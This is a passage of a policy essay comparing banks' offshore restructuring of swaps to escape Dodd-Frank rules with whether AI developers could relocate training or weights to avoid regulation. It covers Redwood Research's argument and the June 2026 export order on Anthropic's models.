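More direct evidence comes from the banks' dealings with their clients. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, describes how Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley asked clients to accept contracts without a parent company's guarantee and booked other trades in London. A European derivatives lawyer estimated that the five banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. In November 2014, Bank of America told clients that it would book all swaps in euros and sterling through its London affiliate, Merrill Lynch International. A spokesman said the bank moved trades only for clients who wanted it to.

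In March 2012, more than a year before the final guidance, Goldman Sachs asked clients for standing permission to move their swaps among its affiliates around the world. An executive familiar with the bank's thinking described this as an option for clients who wanted to take their trades outside US jurisdiction.

The banks had also lobbied hard over the rule itself. Between 2010 and 2013 their representatives met the CFTC more than 300 times, and Goldman Sachs attended at least 160 of those meetings. Levinson identified 50 CFTC employees who had met the five banks ten or more times. By 2015 at least half of those employees worked for large swap dealers or for the dealers' law firms and lobbyists. According to a former bank official, the banks' lead lawyer wondered aloud on a call in 2012 what would happen if the banks stopped guaranteeing the trades. But the lawyer told Reuters that the idea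 came up only after the CFTC had issued its final guidance.

US banks' monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest rate swaps fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014, a drop of nearly 90 percent, according to figures in the investigation from ISDA, the derivatives trade association. Compression cannot explain the drop, because the figures measure new trades each month, not the stock of old ones.

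ISDA calls the trend cross-border fragmentation, which suggests that European dealers had stopped trading with US banks and that one market had split in two. Levinson reports instead that US banks were trading as vigorously as ever, but that the trades they booked in London affiliates with no US guarantee appeared in the data as European banks' trades. Both accounts could be partly true. Bank executives told Reuters that European trading venues had begun to turn US banks away to stay outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to take their business to non-US banks.

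If the executives were right, the banks stood to save more than compliance costs by moving. In the inequality for when moving pays, C should also include the business a bank would lose by remaining a US person.

Levinson notes that some CFTC rules still applied to US banks' operations abroad, including a duty to report swaps to a central data store, and that the de-guaranteed subsidiaries generally stayed registered as dealers. This complicates Beylin's account, because if the CFTC figures still included some of these subsidiaries' trades with foreign parties, moving those trades to London would not have lowered the figures, and something else must explain part of the fall. The contracts and the euro figures leave little doubt that large US banks moved trading offshore, but it is much less certain that this migration accounts for most of the $150 trillion fall in dealers' US notional.

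### Whether the risk moved too

*Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* (Greenberger, 2018) gives the harshest account of de-guaranteeing. Greenberger, who once ran the CFTC's trading and markets division, writes that ISDA privately circulated standard wording for removing guarantees in August 2013, a month after the guidance, without telling the CFTC. ISDA relied on footnote 563 of the guidance's 662 footnotes. According to Greenberger, bank staff in the United States kept making swaps and then assigned the finished contracts to de-guaranteed subsidiaries abroad. He regards this as plain evasion of Dodd-Frank. US taxpayers would still have to rescue one of these banks if poorly regulated swaps brought it down, even though the contracts had moved abroad.

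Beylin argues that US rules still covered swaps that banks conducted from the United States, and that the trades that moved were "truly conducted abroad". His data cannot settle where those trades were conducted, because they record which company is party to a swap, not where its traders sit. A swap negotiated in New York for a London subsidiary looks the same in the data as one negotiated in London.

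The two disagree less about risk. Beylin accepts that a foreign subsidiary's losses could reach its US parent even without a guarantee. For example, the subsidiary's default might count as a default under the parent's own contracts, and a shared brand or shared services could also harm the parent. He still thinks separate incorporation gives the parent significant protection. SIFMA, the banks' lobby, went further in a private memo that Levinson obtained. It told its members that removing guarantees reduced "the perceived transmission of risk to the US financial system" and that regulators should encourage the practice.

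Prices are a rough test of these views. If clients had believed that a US parent might now abandon its London subsidiary, they should have demanded better terms for dealing with it. One hedge fund's lawyer told Reuters he wanted better terms. But investors whom the banks had asked to sign the new contracts said their premiums hardly changed. Perhaps, as Berkovitz supposed, they expected the parent to pay anyway, in which case removing the guarantee changed the regulation much more than the risk. But they may instead have had little bargaining power. JPMorgan told one fund to sign or find another bank, and the fund signed. Either way, V, the yearly cost of working in the new structure, seems to have been low for the banks.

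### Why customers stayed

Beylin explains the overall pattern by who was on the other side of each trade. A London subsidiary could escape most of the CFTC's rules when it traded with a French bank, but not when it traded with an American company, unless the customer moved abroad too.

Moving swaps trading offshore is hard for a customer. A natural gas producer that wants steady interest costs, for example, would need a foreign subsidiary with a real headquarters abroad, and Beylin argues that the staff negotiating the swap would have to work there too. The dealer would then ask how a new company with no gas to sell could pay its debts. If the US parent guaranteed them, US rules would apply again. If the parent gave the subsidiary enough assets to be creditworthy, it could no longer use those assets elsewhere.

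In Beylin's example of that last cost, a lender requires three-quarters of a loan to stay in the foreign subsidiary as security. A parent that needs $25 million would then have to borrow $100 million, and the lender would have to cut its fee rate by 75 percent to match the cost of a direct loan to the parent.

The customer would also save little by moving. Most companies use swaps only occasionally, and non-financial companies hedging ordinary business risks are exempt from the clearing and platform rules. For them, C is small and M is large. The reverse is true for dealers, who trade constantly, bear the heaviest duties and employ experts in legal structuring. Dealers also know one another well enough to manage without some of the protections of US law.

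This explanation fits the data, but the CFTC's rules may also have kept customers in place. The CFTC applied an ownership test to investment funds but not to banks' subsidiaries, so most US-owned funds could not avoid the rules by incorporating in the Cayman Islands. Some of the difference between customers and dealers may therefore come from which entities the rules covered rather than how easily each group could move.

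Many multinationals hedge through a treasury subsidiary, which trades for the whole group. Beylin shows that a US company with a genuine treasury subsidiary abroad could generally have bought swaps there from an unregistered foreign dealer, outside most US rules. Customers also seem to have made little use of this option. Beylin suggests that legal uncertainty, moral reservations or inertia held them back, but warns that this may not last, since new structures take time to spread. For now, the swaps data are consistent with a wider research review by Bruce Carruthers and Naomi Lamoreaux, which found that predictions that businesses would leave after stricter regulation had seldom come true.

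Beylin theorizes that rules protecting customers in their own dealings with a bank tend to hold, because the customer keeps the trade within the law's reach. US customers, for example, kept their rights to risk disclosures and fair dealing. Rules on dealings among the banks themselves are much easier to escape, so the goal of limiting systemic risk suffered most. Transparency suffered less, since a large part of the market stayed in the United States and kept reporting its trades. For frontier AI, the theory suggests that a law covering sales to customers would be harder to escape than one covering training or internal deployment.

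One customer protection failed even though the customers stayed in the US market. Congress had opened the dealers' trading platforms partly so that customers could get the prices dealers gave one another. Some foreign platforms then restricted access by US persons to avoid having to register with the CFTC and admit customers. Dealers could keep trading with each other on those platforms. A US company could still buy swaps at home with every disclosure the law required, but it could not get the prices dealers gave one another abroad.

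## The case that AI developers will restructure as the banks did

If customers tie an activity to a location, as Beylin's theory says, AI developers should be freer to move than the banks were, at least for work done before a sale. A developer can train a model without a buyer, whereas even a swap between dealers needs a second party.

Weights are also easier to transfer than swaps. A bank may need the other party's consent to move a swap to a different affiliate. Export controls aside, an AI developer can copy its weights to an existing foreign subsidiary, or make that subsidiary their legal owner, without asking anyone outside the group.

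Some people who want more AI regulation also worry about this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check who is training large models and cut off customers who break the rules. It warns that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

A developer's savings from moving are harder to estimate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Neither estimate is specific to frontier models, and they give very different results for them. For a model that costs €1 billion to develop, the first would put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 and the second at up to €170 million.

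Delay might cost more than either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that a country gains little by giving up safety rules for such a brief lead. For a single company, though, a brief lead makes each month spent waiting for an audit more expensive, which raises C, the yearly saving from escaping the rule. Abiri also argues that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. If so, a developer would lose something by leaving. But Abiri acknowledges that much of the research behind this argument is about environmental regulation.

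### A game in three steps

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a game in three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it usually starts with conduct on its own territory, where it can detect and punish violations most cheaply.
2. Each company complies, withdraws from the market, or moves the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first country.
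3. The government tolerates these moves or responds to them, with stricter enforcement or by extending its law to conduct abroad.

They often call the relocation "evasion", although it need not break any law.

How easily a company can move abroad depends on its product. A carmaker that shifts its factory abroad still has to bring the cars through a port, where officials can seize them, but a digital service can reach its customers from anywhere. The nearest precedent Lancieri and colleagues give for AI training is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it won on a fair-use defence. European copyright law did not cover copying done in America, so Google could offer the service to European readers without being liable in Europe for the scanning.

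This shows that a company can separate the legally risky step from the sale. It is weaker evidence that companies relocate, because Google was already American and may have given up very little by scanning at home.

The AI Act may contain a similar gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Lancieri et al. and Yew et al. both conclude that this gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

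Governments have also made the third move before. US and EU authorities extended antitrust law to foreign cartels that raise prices at home. After a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires US-based companies to hand over data in response to a warrant or subpoena, wherever the servers are.

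Within one country, the game can end in no regulation, compliance, withdrawal by companies, or a mixed outcome in which some companies escape regulation and the government tolerates it. Swaps regulation ended in the mixed outcome, because the CFTC never adopted its 2016 proposal and in 2020 settled for tolerating those escapes.

Lancieri and colleagues think relocation is "relatively rare", even among digital companies, partly because companies know that governments can respond. A company that expects a response will use a smaller T, the number of years the new structure will last, in the inequality for when moving is profitable. But the possibility of a response deters a company only if it believes the government will act, and a bank that bet in 2013 that the CFTC wouldn't act would have been right.

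Governments also compete with one another. A country with light rules can gain jobs and exports from the companies that move there, while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example, saying that the technology companies that settled there encouraged it to lower taxes and regulatory requirements further. They see four possible results worldwide:

- Countries keep separate rules and tolerate some arbitrage.
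- Countries harmonise their rules.
- Companies adopt one large market's strict rules everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Apple did this with phone chargers.
- Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and the market fragments.

They expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional cooperation, because governments increasingly see AI as a matter of national security. Fragmentation would leave companies plenty of gaps between laws to use, but it would also make governments less willing to let a developer leave.

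It is also unclear whether developers would move out of the United States or into it. In a ProMarket article, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety measures, may invite companies to move operations into the country. Developers already there have less federal regulation to escape.

### How an AI group could copy the banks

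Alder is a hypothetical group of AI companies. Its parent, Alder Inc., is a Delaware corporation whose researchers and executives work in California. Alder Training, a subsidiary in a country with no AI statute, trains the models and owns the weights. Alder Ireland sells access to the models in Europe. Alder Labs has no customers and uses the models only for the group's own research.

If Alder had once been a single company that did everything in California, it could have reached this structure through several separate changes, and it could go further by moving the parent's seat. Most of these changes have a counterpart in offshore swaps trading.

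| What Alder changes | Closest swaps counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Where it trains models | Having staff in London negotiate the swap instead of staff in New York | Alder needs a data centre full of chips, while the bank needed an office |
| Which company owns the weights | Booking the swap in a London subsidiary while New York staff do the work | No outside party has to agree, and the parent can keep a copy |
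| Which company sells access | Choosing which affiliate signs the client's contract | Very little, since the customer stays put in both cases |
| Where the parent has its seat | None, because the banks kept their US parents | The change affects shareholders and taxes for the whole group |

An AI developer would come closest to what the banks did by transferring its model weights to another legal entity. Suppose a US statute applied only to the company that owns a large model. Alder Inc. could assign the weights to Alder Training the day before the statute took effect, while its researchers in California kept working as before. By Greenberger's account, the banks did much the same with completed swaps. Such a statute would be badly drafted, but the CFTC's guidance had a similar weakness.

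The banks could argue that removing a guarantee kept a foreign subsidiary's losses out of the United States, but Alder could not make a similar argument. If criminals used one of its models to attack American hospitals, the damage would happen in America no matter which company owned the weights. The structure could still affect who pays for that damage. Alder Training, like a London subsidiary without a guarantee, might have few assets, and the hospitals would then need a legal way to recover their losses from the parent. Akey and Appel's pollution study suggests that a group protected in this way may also take less care.

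The analogy is weakest for training. A bank can rebook a swap with paperwork, and can reverse the move the same way if the law changes. To move training abroad, Alder would have to find a site, power and chips for a data centre, and a change in the law could then leave the group with an expensive building in the wrong country.

A defender of the analogy could reasonably reply that Alder can build its next data centre abroad instead of moving an existing one. M, the one-off cost of moving, is then the extra cost of the foreign site over a domestic one, which might be small or even negative where electricity is cheap.

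That reply works better for a growing company than for one that already has all the capacity it needs. It also leaves out a risk that Lancieri and colleagues emphasise, which is that large physical assets expose a company to the power of the state where they are located. The London subsidiaries held contracts, whereas Alder would be placing expensive machines under the control of a foreign government, which could pass its own AI law once construction had finished.

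Regulators could also monitor Alder more easily than they could the banks. The banks moved by changing a great many contracts, and public statistics captured those changes poorly. A frontier developer does far fewer large training runs, and each needs a huge facility, so a lack of data would be a poor excuse if regulators failed to respond.

Alder Labs may be able to avoid the AI Act without a foreign address. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Yew and colleagues point out that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A group could therefore describe internal work as research and then use the results in products. This would be arbitrage between legal categories, as when Pandora bought a radio station, and it would cost much less than moving a data centre.

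Yew and colleagues also imagine a company running its AI outside the EU and having a person there read the output and make the final decision about a European. The company could then argue that only a human decision, and no AI output, had entered the EU. A court would probably reject this argument, since according to the Act's preamble, its rules on foreign providers are meant to prevent circumvention. Google made a related argument in Illinois, claiming that the state's biometric privacy law did not apply because the processing happened on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

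### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU "if regulations bite", attributing the warning to its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI did not leave, and leaving would have been withdrawal rather than arbitrage, because the company was American and would have given up its European customers. Abiri cites the report as an example of how companies use fear of losing the AI race to argue against regulation.

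In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, whose attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure its for-profit business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The dispute was mainly about what a charity may do with its assets, so a move would have been weak evidence of whether developers relocate to avoid AI safety rules.

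A threat to move can benefit a company even if it never means to carry it out. If lawmakers soften the rule in response, the company gets the savings without the cost of moving or the yearly inconvenience that would follow. Foreign swap dealers may have benefited this way when CFTC staff backed down over the 2013 advisory. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies used the race for innovation to press California's governor into vetoing a 2024 AI safety bill. They also treat Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold models from Europe as part of their resistance to EU rules.

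Threats are therefore poor evidence that a company plans to move, but also poor evidence that it is bluffing, since the large US banks both lobbied against the rules and moved trades.

### Companies that have moved

None of the best-documented relocations involves a frontier developer moving its training, weights or corporate seat to escape AI oversight. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because much of the AI Act had not yet taken effect when Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of it in 2025. The banks' example makes that timing a less convincing explanation, however, since Goldman Sachs was already preparing its clients more than a year before the CFTC issued its final guidance.

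Companies often move their legal seat for reasons unrelated to AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists companies that have decided to reincorporate elsewhere since mid-2024, including Tesla, Coinbase and Dropbox. Most chose Nevada or Texas. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business from Delaware to Nevada and complained that Delaware's courts had become less predictable. According to Goodwin's *Delaware's Corporate Advantages May Outweigh Benefits of Relocation* (2025), the usual motives are lighter duties to shareholders, more protection for controlling owners and possibly lower taxes. These moves show that a large company can change its legal seat, but doing so would not avoid an AI law that depended on where the company trains its models or finds its customers.

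Start-ups also move their legal seats to raise money. In a "Delaware flip", a German company becomes the subsidiary of a new US parent, often because American venture capital funds prefer to invest through a US parent. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) notes that tax is the main reason companies rarely use a flip to prepare for a stock market listing. Moving the parent may therefore cost a mature company much more than a young one.

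The Berlin AI start-up Langdock moved its parent company in the other direction, from the United States to Germany. In March 2025 its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, said a move to the United States was "still on the table", according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). In June 2026 it emerged that a US company, Langdock Inc., owned all of the business, according to the lawyer Martin Steiger's *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (2026). Langdock moved the parent's seat to Germany that September. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls the move "highly unusual" and puts its cost in the millions.

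Langdock already worked from Berlin, so moving its parent's seat to Germany probably made little difference to its duties under the AI Act, and escaping regulation was hardly the motive. According to *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026), the company presented the move as part of a push for digital sovereignty, along with plans for its own data centre. Some European customers dislike buying from a company with an American parent, and the CLOUD Act gives them a reason. Another German company, Codesphere, replaced its US parent with a European one, and YPOG, the law firm that advised it, says its clients place special emphasis on digital sovereignty. For both companies, the yearly cost of an American seat may have included lost sales.

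Manus is the most instructive case, although it is known for an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports), not for training frontier models. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

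Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the announcement. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but by early May 2026 Beijing had blocked it on national security grounds. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June and that Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

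On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had generated since the sale. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that by September Manus was operating under its original founders. Its ownership was less settled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese technology company Tencent its largest shareholder.

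Manus shows that an AI company can change its headquarters and most of its workforce within months. Its motive is less clear, since a Singapore address might have helped it find foreign investors and customers as well as distance itself from Chinese regulators. The case does not prove that relocation fails, because Beijing reversed only the sale and Manus remained a Singapore company.

The order still undid a finished deal between a company based in Singapore and a buyer in California. Beijing presumably relied on what Manus had built in China before it left, and on founders who still had ties there. A developer in Alder's position would have to consider whether its own government might do something similar. If so, the risk would come after the move, when the group tried to sell the relocated business or bring in a foreign owner. Beijing issued its order less than a year after Manus rebranded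 in Singapore.

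## The case that frontier developers cannot leave the United States

Beijing acted after Manus had moved to Singapore. Washington could stop an American developer much earlier, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood considers a developer that wants to move out of the federal government's reach, perhaps because of strict new rules or because an administration has turned its powers against the company. Redwood argues that the president could block the move under existing law and probably would.

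### What a developer would have to take with it

A developer could move its headquarters to Toronto and keep renting compute from Microsoft or Amazon, but those companies would still have to obey US orders. Redwood therefore assumes that a developer seeking full independence must move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern what companies may send out of the United States, already cover AI chips. Taking a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the developer keeps it for its own use. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress.

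The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and Redwood thinks the phrase is broad enough to cover frontier AI leaving US control. A developer that left its chips behind would still need to deal with foreigners to do things like rent offices or open a bank account, so the president could use IEEPA to stop its money and weights from leaving. People who break either law can go to prison.

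Staff are harder to keep in the country. Redwood identifies no power that would stop an engineer from leaving, and it concedes that individuals could probably take their own money with them.

Redwood also thinks a developer could not leave unnoticed. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Any bank, cloud company or shipping firm that helped would also be breaking the law, so the developer would have to do almost everything itself.

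A developer could instead abandon its US assets and start again abroad. Redwood expects that a developer that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was extremely far ahead. The company would lose its American investors and access to any international bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States, which would make it hard even to pay salaries. It would also need new chips from suppliers that the US government can pressure. If it took its weights illegally, a highly capable model would appear abroad with no large training run to explain it.

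This last step, a forecast about competition, is less solid than the legal steps. It relies partly on most of the developers' compute being in the United States, and Redwood says it found no good estimates covering every frontier company.

Redwood also has to show that a president would use these powers. It compares a frontier developer leaving to Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative". Redwood expects Washington to block even a move to an allied country, perhaps limiting the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting the company off from US cloud services. The United States has pressured allies before, as when it used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

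If all this is right, a developer that threatens to leave the United States is bluffing, and lawmakers can ignore the threat.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The San Francisco developer Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's more restricted Mythos model, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

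The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the requirement also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

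*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of why this was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

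On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of shutdown.

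Anthropic was not trying to leave the country, so the episode tested only part of Redwood's argument. It showed that the executive can bind a single developer within hours, without Congress, and that a developer may obey even when it thinks the order is wrong. Few officials need to agree to such an order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

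Blocking a relocation might also have fewer drawbacks for the government than the June order did. That order cut American customers off from two models, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. An order against shipping weights to a new foreign headquarters would let American customers keep their existing service.

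### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, and the government does not have to publish them or invite comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

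Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation that allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's bureau, to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement can come close to a ban. The other is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* believed Commerce had never used this power before.

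The order covered people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts both sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exports. If an Indian engineer without permanent residence works in California and her employer shows her a controlled design, the law treats this as an export to India.

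Lawyers doubt that answering a user's prompt is an export of either kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions that support this view, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also mentions a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

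Commerce might reply that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay cites a precedent that weakens this argument. The deemed export rule excludes finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

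Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build something like a cyber weapon. This argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreign user. The letter did not mention individual answers.

Commerce also stretched a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to cover every foreigner in the world. Four House members from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's consultation and public notice process for emerging technologies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

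IEEPA might have been a still weaker basis. The Harvard essay notes that an amendment to the law protects "informational materials" from its controls, and that Fable and its answers arguably qualify. This is a problem for Redwood, which relies on IEEPA to block transfers of weights as well as money. A developer could try to argue that its weights are informational materials, although the exception would not help if the president had frozen its bank account.

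Most of these doubts concern remote use, however. A relocating developer must send a file of model weights to a data centre in another country, which is much more like an ordinary export. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A court could therefore have struck down the June order and still upheld one against moving the weights. Commerce would have had trouble using the military intelligence rule to block a transfer to Norway, say, because it would have to explain how Chinese or Russian spies were likely to get the file from there. The emerging technology power is not limited to a list of countries, as that rule is.

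Redwood goes too far in treating the removal of weights as illegal from the outset. The Biden administration added some weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it. Fable and Mythos have needed no licence since 30 June, as Lutnick confirmed in an announcement reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A developer that copied its weights abroad before the government issued a new order might break no export rule. The government can issue an order in an afternoon, but only after it realises that one is needed.

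### Why a foreign subsidiary gives less protection

A New York bank could escape most US swaps rules on a trade with a French bank by trading through a London subsidiary, because the subsidiary was not a US person. Under export controls, foreign status has the opposite effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of a foreign person does not mention ownership, and it includes any company that is neither incorporated in the United States nor "organized to do business" there.

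Alder Training, the overseas subsidiary of the invented Alder group, is therefore a foreign person even though its American parent, Alder Inc., owns every share. If Alder Inc. had received a letter like Anthropic's, it would have needed a licence to send its weights to Alder Training.

| What the US parent does | Under the 2013 swaps guidance | Under an export order like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a foreign branch | The branch is a US person, so the rules apply | Sending weights there needs a licence, because they leave the country |
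| Uses a foreign subsidiary without a guarantee | Most rules drop away if the other party is also foreign | Sending weights there needs a licence, because they leave the country and go to a foreign person |
| Puts the subsidiary's name on the paperwork but keeps the work at home | Most rules drop away, since CFTC staff did not enforce their 2013 advisory | Possibly no licence, if the weights stay in the US and no foreign person gets access |

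The last row shows a possible gap. Under the export definition, a transfer of ownership counts as an export by itself only for spacecraft. Alder Inc. could perhaps assign legal title in the weights to Alder Training while keeping the file in California and letting only Americans open it. Alder Training could not run the model abroad, but Alder Inc. could still use the transfer to avoid a law that applied only to a model's owner.

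Export controls also apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The Export Control Reform Act (as reproduced by CustomsMobile) covers reexports, which means sending an item from one foreign country to another. If Alder Training lawfully received the weights and wanted to send them to Alder Ireland, Commerce could require another licence. The CFTC had no comparable authority over a swap once two foreign companies had signed it.

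US law does not always treat a company incorporated abroad as foreign. The rules for screening foreign investment depend on who controls a company. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 800.216 Foreign person*, a company that is organised abroad and operates only there is not a foreign person, because it belongs to a US parent under American control. Officials who want to stop technology from leaving the country still have good reason to treat that subsidiary as foreign, since it may have to obey another government whoever owns it.

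### Austria's invitation

While the June order was still in force, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, proposing that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic within its borders. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he didn't say how this could happen and expected people to doubt that it was possible. UC Today's *Anthropic in the EU?* adds that the letter didn't specify whether he wanted a subsidiary, a licensing deal or something larger.

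The June order would have blocked any move to Europe that involved sending model weights. A European subsidiary would have been a foreign person, and moving Anthropic's legal seat to Vienna would have left the weights on its American servers. Either way, the company would have needed a licence from the department that had just cut off its foreign users. Anthropic could have moved only people, money and future work to Europe, and Redwood would expect IEEPA to hold up the money.

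Nothing suggests that the proposal got far. Anthropic did not immediately respond, and *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) rated the proposal's chances as slim. The order ended two days after the letter became public. The European Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model more than it wanted the company to move to the EU. On 1 July it said it would "intensify" its discussions with Anthropic, but MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that these were about letting the EU's cybersecurity agency use Mythos. The Commission had earlier objected that measures like the order "should not be discriminatory against partners", Euronews (2026) reported.

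### How far the argument goes

Redwood's case depends on the executive branch wanting to use its powers, and it may not. The CFTC had authority over foreign swaps but mostly chose not to use it against banks' foreign subsidiaries. Lutnick imposed the controls on Anthropic but dropped them within three weeks.

His order is also an uncertain guide to how the government would treat other developers. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. In mid-June the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. A company on better terms with the White House might get its licence.

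Even so, the mere possibility of an order changes the calculation. The invented firm that could save $50 million a year by moving would come out $60 million ahead after five years. If the government instead blocks the move just after the firm has spent its $90 million on it, the firm loses the $90 million. Write p for the chance of that happening. Moving then pays on average only if

(1 − p) × 60 > p × 90

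so p has to be below 40 percent. This leaves out the risk of prison, which executives would presumably weigh rather heavily.

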